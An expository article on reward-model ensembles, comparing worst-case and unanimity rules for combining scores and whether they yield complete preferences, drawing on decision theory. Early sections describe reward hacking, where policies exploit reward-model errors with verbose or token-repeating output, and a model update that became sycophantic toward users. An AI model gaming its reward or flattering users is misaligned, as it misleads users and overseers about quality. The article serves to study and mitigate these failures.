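# Complete and incomplete preferences in reward-model ensembles: worst-case rules and unanimity rules

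## Reward-model ensembles and what it means for preferences to be complete

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates, as a single number, how good a person would judge an AI system's output to be. Developers use reward models to train and steer language models because asking people about every output would be too slow. Some developers train several reward models for the same job. The set is called a reward-model ensemble, each model in it is a member, and R_i stands for the i-th member.

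An ensemble gives each output a list of numbers, so a developer needs a rule for deciding which of two outputs is better. One rule compares the lowest number in each list. It ranks every pair of outputs, so in decision theory the resulting preferences are called complete. Another rule counts one output as better only when all the members agree. This leaves many pairs unranked, so the preferences are incomplete. Several well-known arguments about AI safety assume that an agent's preferences are incomplete.

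### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

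The judgements are usually comparisons: a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the probability that a rater prefers y₂ to y₁ as

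σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. This matters when comparing scores from different ensemble members.

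Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. A reward model fitted to a finite set of comparisons will score some bad responses too high, and the harder developers optimise the policy for high scores, the more of these mistakes they turn up. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that the raters' comparisons stay fixed while training moves the policy towards text unlike anything in them, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. Lambert's examples of responses that score too high include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

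This is usually called reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the learned score as rising throughout, while quality by the true standard rises at first and then often falls.

### Best-of-n selection and the KL penalty

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far the selected responses have moved from the policy's ordinary output. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 8.4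 for n = 12,500, the largest number that Coste and colleagues tried.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It raises the probability of high-scoring responses, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts x and over the responses y that π produces. The KL term is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref would rarely give. Lambert reports that this penalty was still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF in 2026.

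The number β sets how heavily distance from the reference policy is penalised relative to reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) states the well-known solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the optimised policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and if the extra point was a mistake, the policy now makes that mistake almost every time. The penalty limits how far an error can move the policy, but as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it doesn't correct the error, and it also limits changes that would be real improvements.

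Both methods, in this standard form, require exactly one number per response, so anyone using an ensemble with them first has to reduce each response's list of scores to a single number.

### Why developers train more than one

Reward models are combined in an ensemble because they should make different mistakes, so if one member overrates a response, the others may not. Coste and colleagues' default ensemble has five members trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differs, which changes the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed of the much longer pretraining stage to make the members differ more.

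Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The first is averaging, but a single member's large overestimate still pulls the average up. The second, worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest score, min_i R_i(x, y), so the combined score overestimates a response only if every member does. The third subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from their average, which penalises disagreement. More recently, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds its training target from the lowest of several reward estimates and puts it inside the same KL-penalised objective.

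None of this helps much with errors that all the members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) quantifies the problem for averaging. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J times that of a single member. Averaging five members with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to a fifth, but with a correlation of 0.5 it cuts the variance only to three fifths, about the same as averaging 1.7 independent members. Shared errors also can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member scores a response two points too high, the scores are the same as if the response really were two points better, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. Agreement among members is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, whatever rule a developer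 applies to the scores.

The members of an ensemble can also estimate different things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added, among other changes, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

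### Preferences, ties and gaps

A preference relation is a set of comparisons between options. An option can be anything someone wants to rank, such as a single response, a trajectory (the whole course of an agent's run) or an entire policy. We can start from one relation, "at least as good as", and define the others from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) does.

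- f is better than g if f is at least as good as g and g is not at least as good as f.
- f and g are tied, and an agent is indifferent between them, if each is at least as good as the other.
- f and g are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

A preference relation is transitive if f is at least as good as h whenever f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h. It is complete if, for every two options, one is at least as good as the other. Completeness allows ties but rules out incomparable pairs.

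When neither of two options is better, they may be tied or incomparable. A small improvement to one option can distinguish these cases, because it always breaks a tie but can leave incomparable options incomparable. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates this with ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If pistachio and mint were tied, this person would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. These preferences can't be represented by giving each flavour a single number, with higher numbers meaning "better" and equal numbers meaning "no preference", because pistachio's number would have to equal those of both mints, which must differ. Decision theorists call the small improvement a sweetening. For an ensemble, a sweetening is a small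 change to an option that raises its score under every member.

Not everyone accepts that such cases show a real gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* records the view that the options have a ranking that people cannot discover, and the view that "better" is merely vague in these cases. Others hold that the options stand in a fourth positive relation, "on a par", and keep the word "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation. These disputes are about human values and the meaning of "better", so they matter less for an ensemble, where a developer can write down the comparison rule and anyone can check whether it leaves pairs unranked.

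How an ensemble's members differ affects how to interpret gaps in its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that more knowledge would resolve in exactly one way from incompleteness that has several possible resolutions or none. Five members that differ only in their random seeds look like five estimates of one true reward, so their disagreement plausibly reflects ignorance of that reward. When one member scores safety and another scores user satisfaction, there may be no single correct ranking to discover.

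Saying that two options are incomparable also leaves open what an agent will do. Thornley defines a lack of preference between two options as choosing between them at random when offered both. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, takes it to mean that the agent keeps whichever option it already has.

### Two rules, one pair of options

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and they score two options as follows.

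| Option | R_1 | R_2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An option's score vector is the list of rewards that the members give it, so A's is (1, 3) and B's is (3, 2).

The worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin, ranks options by the lowest reward any member gives them. It puts B above A because B's lowest reward is 2 and A's is 1, even though the second member scores A higher.

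Under the unanimity rule, f is at least as good as g only if every member scores f at least as high as g. The first member scores B above A and the second scores A above B, so neither option is at least as good as the other, and the two are incomparable.

Sweetening A to (1.1, 3.1) changes neither rule's result, because B still has the higher minimum and each member still gives the same option the higher score. A third option C, with the score vector (2, 5), has a lowest score of 2, the same as B's, so the worst-case rule ties them. Raising both of C's scores by 0.1 breaks the tie in C's favour. Under the unanimity rule, B and C are incomparable both before and after this sweetening.

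The same two members, with the same scores, can therefore produce either complete or incomplete preferences, so knowing that a system uses an ensemble doesn't tell us whether its preferences are complete. There is some reason to expect ordinary training to produce complete preferences, because *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* suggests that a one-dimensional reward signal presumably cannot encourage preference gaps. The question matters because people make at least four claims about agents with incomplete preferences, and a reader might apply those claims to any agent trained on an ensemble.

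- Each member has a veto, as in Wentworth's picture of an agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change.
- When the members disagree, the agent stays put and keeps what it has.
- The agent can be exploited or will waste opportunities, a charge that Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, press against incomplete preferences and that *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects.
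- The agent will let people shut it down, because, as Thornley proposes, it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths and so will not pay to change when shutdown comes.

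## Rewriting an objective as a rule for comparing two options

Developers usually write an objective as something to maximise, but completeness is a property of comparisons. The first test for an ensemble objective therefore starts by rewriting it as a rule for when one option, f, is at least as good as another, g. The preferences are incomplete if there is a pair of options for which, under this rule, neither is at least as good as the other.

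Under the worst-case rule, f is at least as good as g when

min_i R_i(f) ≥ min_i R_i(g).

Each side of the comparison is a single number, and of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the rule always ranks one option at least as high as the other.

The unanimity rule also contains a minimum, but it subtracts first. Under this rule, f is at least as good as g when

min_i [ R_i(f) − R_i(g) ] ≥ 0.

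Requiring the smallest of the members' differences to be nonnegative is the same as requiring every member to score f at least as high as g. Swapping f and g reverses the sign of every difference. So when some members score f higher and others score g higher, the smallest difference is negative in either order, and neither option passes the test against the other.

Both calculations below compare option A, which has the score vector (1, 3), with option B, which has (3, 2). A comparison passes if its result is zero or more.

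| Comparison | Difference of the minima | Each member's difference | Minimum of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 and 1 | −2 |
| B against A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 and −1 | −1 |

The worst-case rule passes B against A. The unanimity rule passes neither comparison.

### Any single score gives complete preferences

The argument for the worst-case rule does not depend on the number being a minimum, so it applies to any rule that gives each option f a real number V(f) and counts f as at least as good as g exactly when V(f) ≥ V(g). For any f and g, either V(f) ≥ V(g) or V(g) ≥ V(f), so the preferences are complete. If V(f) ≥ V(g) and V(g) ≥ V(h), then V(f) ≥ V(h), so they are also transitive.

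The objective ranks every pair of options whatever the formula for V. V can be an average, a minimum, an average minus a penalty for disagreement, or the output of another neural network that takes all the scores as input. Every pair is still ranked even if V penalizes disagreement very heavily.

The lemma requires V(f) to depend on f alone. The minimum of the differences, min_i [ R_i(f) − R_i(g) ], does not qualify because it also depends on g. If a developer fixes one baseline b in advance and scores every option by min_i [ R_i(f) − R_i(b) ], each option has its own number and the preferences are complete. The lemma covers only the options that V scores. If V scores only responses, for example, the lemma does not show that preferences over policies are complete.

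Giving each option a single number is sufficient for completeness but not necessary. For example, a refinement of the worst-case rule called leximin is complete without reducing each option to one number. Leximin compares two options' lowest scores, then their second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. Option C, which scores (2, 5), ties with B under the worst-case rule, but leximin ranks C higher because C's second-lowest score is 5 and B's is 3.

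Leximin sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and compares two options at the first place where their sorted lists differ. The option with the larger number there is better, and options with identical lists tie. This covers every pair of options, so leximin is complete. It is also transitive. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then at the first place where the three lists are not all equal, f's number is at least g's and g's is at least h's, with at least one of these inequalities strict. f's number is therefore larger than h's there, so f is better than h. Tied options have identical sorted lists, so they compare the same way with every other option, and transitivity also holds when there are ties.

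When scores can be any real numbers and the ensemble has at least two members, no function V that assigns each option a single number can reproduce the leximin ranking. For each real number x, take one option that scores (x, x + 1) and another that scores (x, x + 2). Leximin ranks the second above the first, so V would have to give it a higher value, leaving an interval between the two values. Both options for a larger x rank above both options for a smaller x, so the intervals for different x cannot overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more real numbers than rational numbers, so V cannot exist. In practice, a developer compares finitely many options and can number them by rank. Still, the example shows that preferences can be complete even when no single score represents them.

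### What agreement among the members implies

If every member scores f at least as high as g, the worst-case rule agrees. Let j be a member that gives f its lowest score. Then

min_i R_i(f) = R_j(f) ≥ R_j(g) ≥ min_i R_i(g).

The first inequality holds because every member, including j, scores f at least as high as g. The second holds because no score of g is below g's minimum.

The worst-case rule keeps every ranking on which the members agree, but it also ranks some pairs on which they don't. A and B are one such pair, because the second member disagrees with their worst-case ranking.

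A strict preference under the unanimity rule can become a tie under the worst-case rule. For example, the unanimity rule ranks C, at (2, 5), above an option at (2, 4), because one member scores C higher and neither scores it lower. The worst-case rule ties them because both have a lowest score of 2. If every member scores f strictly higher than g, the first inequality in the proof becomes strict, so the worst-case rule also ranks f strictly above g. Leximin preserves every strict preference of the unanimity rule, because raising any score without lowering another improves the sorted list.

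The unanimity rule is complete if and only if there is no pair of options, f and g, for which one member scores f strictly higher and another scores g strictly higher. A member that scores two options equally doesn't make the rule incomplete, because equal scores are consistent with either order.

This condition becomes much harder to meet once the options include policies that randomise. Suppose two members give response D scores of (0, 0), E scores of (1, 2) and F scores of (3, 3). Both rank them F, E, D, so the unanimity rule is complete over the three responses. Now compare always giving E with a policy that gives D half the time and F half the time. The mixed policy averages 1.5 under each member, which is higher than the first member's score for E but lower than the second's, so the two policies are incomparable.

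For the unanimity rule to rank every pair of randomised policies, the members' rewards must match in the relative sizes of the gaps between responses, as well as in their order. This means that each member's rewards must equal a positive multiple of any other's plus a constant, leaving aside members that give every response the same score. Separately trained reward models will hardly ever satisfy this exactly, so we should expect the rule to leave some pairs of randomised policies unranked.

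### How wide a gap is

We can measure a gap by adding the same amount t to each of A's scores. This raises A's minimum by t, so under the worst-case rule A ties with B only at t = 1, where A's scores become (2, 4). B is better for any smaller t, and A is better for any larger t.

Under the unanimity rule, A becomes at least as good as B only when t reaches 2, which gives A the scores (3, 5). B is at least as good as A only when t is −1 or lower. Between these values, the two are incomparable. A's original score minus B's is 1 for one member and −2 for the other, and the width of the range, 3, is the distance between these two numbers. The range is narrower when the members nearly agree on how A compares with B, so a modest improvement to one option can be enough to make the two comparable.

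Two options tie under the unanimity rule only if every ensemble member gives them equal scores. This is rare with real-valued rewards, so most pairs in which the rule ranks neither option higher are incomparable.

### Giving up completeness or giving up independence

Economists developed the theory of both rules long before reward models existed. They built on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s. Its axioms include completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. For policies, mixing f with h means following f with probability α and h otherwise. An agent that satisfies these axioms and a continuity condition ranks options by the average of a single utility function.

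Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of these axioms (quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). He doubted that rationality requires a definite preference between all possible lotteries. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he developed a parallel theory without it and gave conditions under which there is a linear utility function u such that u(f) > u(g) whenever f is better than g. But u(f) > u(g) doesn't imply that f is better, because u also assigns numbers to incomparable options. Similarly, an ensemble's average score is higher for f whenever f is better under the unanimity rule, but a higher average doesn't imply that the members agree. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (1964), Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It does hold when a finite number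 of linear functions define the preference order, as they do for an ensemble that scores policies by their average rewards.

We need more than one utility function to represent both the pairs a preference ranks and the pairs it leaves unranked. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001, journal version 2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a preference relation satisfying the standard axioms apart from completeness can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The proof assumes that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, which is true of any finite list of responses. So any incomplete preference that satisfies the other axioms behaves like a unanimity rule over some set of utility functions, even if it wasn't designed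 as one.

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, also drops completeness, but here the disagreement is about probabilities. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. In Bewley's model, an option's utility depends on the state of the world, and the agent has a set of probability distributions over the states. The agent prefers one option to another if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The preferences are complete only if the set contains a single distribution.

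Independence survives in these models for a simple reason. When f and g are both mixed with h, each member's difference becomes

α R_i(f) + (1 − α) R_i(h) − α R_i(g) − (1 − α) R_i(h) = α [ R_i(f) − R_i(g) ].

The scores of h cancel and the sign of each difference stays the same, so mixing in h does not change whether the members all rank the two options the same way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) instead kept completeness in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and a second holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on black from the first urn than on black from the second, and feel the same about red. No single probability fits this pattern, because black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely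 in the second urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt the explanation that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences have this worst-case form exactly when they satisfy five axioms, one of which is that the preferences are complete and transitive. Instead of full independence, they assume certainty-independence, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a constant option, one that has the same value in every state. In an ensemble, suppose we mix options f and g, each with weight α, with an option that every member scores at c. The minimum score for f becomes α min_i R_i(f) + (1 − α)c, and the minimum for g changes in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change. Mixing with other options can change which member gives the lowest score, so full independence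 can fail. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging, where one option does well in exactly the states where another does badly.

The next table adds a third rule, which ranks options by a weighted average of the members' scores with weights fixed in advance.

| Property | Unanimity rule | Worst-case rule | Fixed weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
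| Complete | Only if no members strictly disagree | Yes | Yes |
| Independence, any third option | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Independence, constant third option | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fixed average satisfies every axiom because it sets each member's weight in advance. The worst-case and unanimity rules leave the weights open, so each violates one axiom.

Bewley's theory also doesn't fully determine what an agent chooses. Two agents with the same incomplete preferences can pick different options from the same menu, as long as nothing else on it is better than what they picked, whereas two agents who follow the same worst-case rule can differ only over ties. Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, under which an agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative, but he says explicitly that this assumption doesn't follow from rationality. He also points out that defining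 preference by choice rules out incomparability, because a person who picks x over y either will or won't take a small bribe to switch. He thinks preferences explain some choices but not others.

Some decision theorists doubt that incomplete preferences should satisfy independence. Lederman imagines a consumer choosing between bundles of apples and oranges, written as (apples, oranges) relative to what they have now. The consumer has no preference between their current holdings, (0, 0), and either of the trades (4, −2) and (−2, 4). A coin toss between the two trades averages (1, 1), so a unanimity rule over averages ranks the toss above the current holdings. But the consumer will end up with one of the trades, and prefers neither to what they have now. Lederman concludes that they shouldn't prefer the toss, and gives up independence.

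The same numbers can describe two reward models scoring two responses. Both members score a policy that alternates between the responses higher on average than the current response, but at least one member scores each individual response lower than the current one. Whether or not Lederman is right about rationality, requiring the members to agree about whole policies doesn't ensure that they agree on every response.

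Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, objects on different grounds. Suppose someone has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black, and is offered a bet that pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white. They might accept it but have no settled view about the same bet with every amount multiplied by 100,000. Independence rules this out for a person whose utility is linear in money. A unanimity rule with a fixed set of members has the same limitation, because multiplying every member's score difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign. A developer who wants to require more agreement when the stakes are higher has to add that requirement separately.

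### Treating the member's index as an unknown state

These theories use one utility function and many probability distributions, while an ensemble has many reward functions and often no probabilities. We can apply them to an ensemble by treating which member is right as the unknown state of the world. Option f has the value R_i(f) in state i, so its score vector lists its value in every state. A probability distribution over states becomes a set of nonnegative weights w_i, one for each member, that sum to 1. Expected utility becomes the weighted average Σ_i w_i R_i(f).

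The worst case over members is then the lowest weighted average over all weightings. A weighted average can't be below the lowest score, and putting all the weight on the lowest-scoring member gives exactly that score. Unanimity over members is likewise equivalent to unanimity over weightings. If every member scores f at least as high as g, so does every weighted average, and the converse holds because each member on its own is one of the weightings. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, state the general version, in which agreement across a set of probabilities is equivalent to agreement across all mixtures of them.

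A developer needn't allow every weighting, though. If the first member has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A's weighted average is 3 − 2w and B's is 2 + w, so B is ahead whenever w is more than 1/3. If the developer is confident that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, every permitted weighting favours B, and the unanimity rule ranks B above A. The rule leaves the pair unranked only if the developer allows weightings on both sides of 1/3.

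The translation has some requirements of its own.

- Mixing must average the scores. This holds when the options are policies and each member scores a policy by its average reward. A single response can't be mixed with another, so independence has no meaning for single responses.
- The members must share a scale. The theory compares utilities across states, and here that means comparing one member's number with another's, which the minimum does but the unanimity rule doesn't.
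- There must be constant options, meaning options that all members score alike, because certainty-independence refers to them. An ensemble may have none among its actual responses. Mixing can sometimes produce one: a policy that gives A a third of the time and B otherwise scores 7/3 under both members.
- To derive a rule from the axioms, the theorems need a rich set of options, covering every combination of outcomes across the states. Real policies produce only some score vectors. A developer who has already written down the rule can go the other way, from the rule to the axioms it satisfies, and that direction doesn't need the full set.

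The unanimity rule for members also differs slightly from Bewley's version, which concerns strict preference and gives every state a positive probability. The unanimity rule allows weightings that give some members zero weight, and it fits the weak-preference version that Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues prove.

When the members score different goals, the weights represent how much each goal matters, and no member is the "right" one. The arithmetic is the same, but the sets of utilities in Dubra and colleagues' theorem describe this case better than sets of probabilities do.

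### The worst-case rule as a cautious completion

With this translation, a 2010 result by Gilboa and colleagues connects the two rules. They describe a decision-maker with two preference relations. The "objectively rational" relation contains the preferences she can convince others are right, and may be incomplete. The "subjectively rational" relation contains the preferences others can't convince her are wrong, and is complete because she has to choose in the end. Two conditions link these relations.

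- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if f is a constant option and g is not objectively at least as good as f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Their Theorem 3 assumes that both relations are transitive and continuous, respect dominance and don't treat all options as equal. The objective relation also satisfies independence and can compare any two constant options, while the subjective one is complete and satisfies certainty-independence. These assumptions, together with Consistency and Caution, hold exactly when one utility function and one closed, convex set of probabilities represent both relations, the objective one through the unanimity rule and the subjective one through the worst-case rule.

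To see why the two conditions force the minimum for an ensemble, let m be the lowest score that any member gives to g, and suppose the complete relation ties g with a constant option at level c.

If c were above m, there would be a constant option d between them. Some member scores g at m, which is below d, so g is not unanimously at least as good as d. By Caution, d is then at least as good as g. But g ties with c, which is better than d, so this is a contradiction. If c were below m, every member would score g at least as high as a constant option at m. By Consistency, g would then be at least as good as that option, which is better than c, and this contradicts the tie between g and c. So c equals m, and g's value is its lowest score from any member.

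In *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio (2016) calls worst-case preferences a cautious completion of unanimous ones. A completion keeps the existing rankings and ranks every pair of options that was left unranked. An agent that chooses by the completed relation has complete preferences, even if its designers began with an incomplete relation.

The incomplete relation can also be recovered from the complete one. Gilboa and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who kept only the worst-case rankings that hold however both options are mixed with a third. These rankings form the unanimity relation over the same set of probabilities.

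Consistency is hard to object to, since without it the final ranking could contradict a comparison on which all the members agree. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution "a much more demanding assumption", and acknowledge that the worst-case rule is extreme when the set of probabilities represents hard evidence. Suppose four members of an ensemble score a response at 10 and the fifth scores it at 2, while all five score another response at 2.1. Caution favours the second response because one member scores the first below 2.1, even though the first averages 8.4. If the fifth member's score is a mistake, the completed ranking will be based on that mistake.

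Without Caution, a completion that satisfies Consistency can be less extreme. Gilboa and colleagues note that the complete relation can then take its minimum over a smaller set of probabilities, and that this set shrinks to a single probability if the relation also satisfies independence. For an ensemble, using a single probability gives the fixed weighted average.

In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) complete the same unanimity relation by scoring each option as α times its worst case plus (1 − α) times its best case. In the five-member example, the first response scores 2α + 10(1 − α), so the rule picks the second response, which scores 2.1, only if α is above 0.9875, very close to the pure worst case. Frick and colleagues replace Caution with the requirement that f rank above g whenever f is better on both security and potential,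 which they define by comparing each option with prospects that are certain.

Cerreia-Vioglio weakens Caution differently. His completions include rules that add an amount to the score under each weighting before taking the minimum. If that amount is large for weightings that rely almost entirely on one member, one member's low score no longer decides the result. Each of these alternatives still gives every option a single number, so a developer can make the worst-case rule much less pessimistic without making its preferences incomplete.

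## Where the minimum is taken: each response or the whole policy

A policy produces many different responses. To score it by its worst case, a developer has to average over the responses and take the lowest score among the ensemble's members, and the result can depend on which step comes first. The second test for an ensemble objective is to check the order of these steps.

The response-level minimum takes the lowest reward for each response, then averages over what the policy π produces:

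E_π[ min_i R_i(x, y) ].

The policy-level minimum averages each member's reward over what the policy produces, then takes the lowest average:

min_i E_π[ R_i(x, y) ].

Both formulas give each policy a single number, so both rank every pair of policies, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes.

The rankings can still differ. Suppose two members score three responses to a prompt: X gets (0, 2), Y gets (2, 0) and Z gets (0.5, 0.5).

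| Policy | Average R_1 | Average R_2 | Response-level minimum | Policy-level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between X and Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy-level rule prefers the coin flip to Z. The response-level rule prefers Z, because whichever response the coin selects, one member scores it 0.

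The response-level value is never higher than the policy-level value. On each response, the lowest score is at most any member's score, so the average of the lowest scores is at most every member's average, including the lowest one. The two values are equal only if the same member gives the lowest score, or ties for it, on every response the policy produces.

### Unanimity and independence

Both members give the coin flip a higher expected score than Z, so the unanimity rule ranks the coin flip higher. The response-level rule ranks Z higher. It respects unanimity between single responses, so replacing some of a policy's responses with ones that every member scores at least as high can't lower the policy's response-level value. But it doesn't always respect unanimity between policies, because it can rank one policy above another that every member scores higher on average. The policy-level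 rule respects both kinds of unanimity.

The response-level minimum is ordinary expected utility with one new reward function, R_min(x, y) = min_i R_i(x, y), so it satisfies independence.

The policy-level minimum can reverse its ranking of two responses when each is mixed in equal proportion with a third. It ranks Z above X, by 0.5 to 0. But when each is mixed half and half with Y, the mixture of X and Y averages (1, 1) and scores 1, while the mixture of Z and Y averages (1.25, 0.25) and scores only 0.25. Under the response-level rule, the mixture with X scores 0 and the mixture with Z scores 0.25, so the ranking stays the same.

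Only the policy-level minimum is a Gilboa–Schmeidler rule over the members, where each member represents a possible state of the world. The reversal is an instance of the hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to allow. Their uncertainty aversion axiom requires a mixture of two tied options to be at least as good as either. X and Y tie at 0, and the policy-level rule values the coin flip between them at 1. The response-level rule also satisfies this axiom, since it values X, Y and the coin flip at 0. The axiom it violates is monotonicity, which requires one option to rank at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good in every state. The coin flip is better than Z whichever member is right, yet the response-level rule ranks it lower.

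### Which errors each minimum guards against

Economists disagree about whether a coin flip is a real hedge. In a 1961 criticism, Raiffa argued that people who dislike unknown odds can hedge by randomising their choices. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing matters, because a randomisation before the state is settled hedges only from the point of view of someone who hasn't yet seen its result. Once the coin has selected X, the agent has an option worth (0, 2), with no hedge left. If the agent could then choose again by the policy-level rule, it would switch to Z, so it may not carry out its own plan.

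For an ensemble, the choice depends partly on how the members might be wrong. If one member is right about every response, the coin flip averages 1, and the response-level value of 0 is too low. But if the first member is right about X and the second about Y, both responses are worth 0, and the policy-level value of 1 is too high.

The response-level minimum allows for this second possibility. It equals the policy-level minimum over a larger set of reward functions, which contains every function that can be built by choosing one member's score for each response. For X and Y there are four such functions, and one of them gives both responses 0. The larger set always contains R_min, which scores every response at least as low as any other function in the set does, so hedging against it never helps.

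The response-level value doesn't overestimate a policy's true average reward if, for each response, at least one member doesn't overrate it, and this can be a different member for each response. The policy-level value avoids overestimating only if at least one member doesn't overrate the policy on average. The response-level value is never higher than the policy-level value, so it avoids overestimating whenever the policy-level value does, but it is more often needlessly low.

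The response-level minimum suits members that differ only in their random seeds, because there is little reason to expect the same member to be right about every response. It fits less well when each member represents a group of people, since a group can reasonably accept some responses it dislikes if the policy serves it well overall.

### Time steps, trajectories and policies

When an agent acts over many steps, a developer can take the minimum in more places. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several rewards at once, already have names for these options. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish three, according to where the developer applies the function that turns several rewards into one number.

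- Scalarised expected returns (SER) average each reward over everything the policy does, then apply the function. With a minimum, this is the policy-level rule.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) apply the function to the total rewards of each trajectory, then average over trajectories. With a minimum, this is the response-level rule, with a trajectory in place of a response.
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) apply the function at every time step, then add up the results.

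All three lead to the same best policy if the function is a weighted average. With a nonlinear function such as the minimum, the result can depend on whether averaging or combining comes first, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes for SER and ESR. All three give different results in a two-step task using the same X, Y and Z.

| Policy | Minimum at each step | Minimum for each trajectory | Minimum for the whole policy |
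|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: X twice or Y twice | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X, then Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Z twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two members' totals for X followed by Y are (2, 2), so the imbalance disappears within one trajectory, whereas with the coin flip it disappears only when averaged across trajectories.

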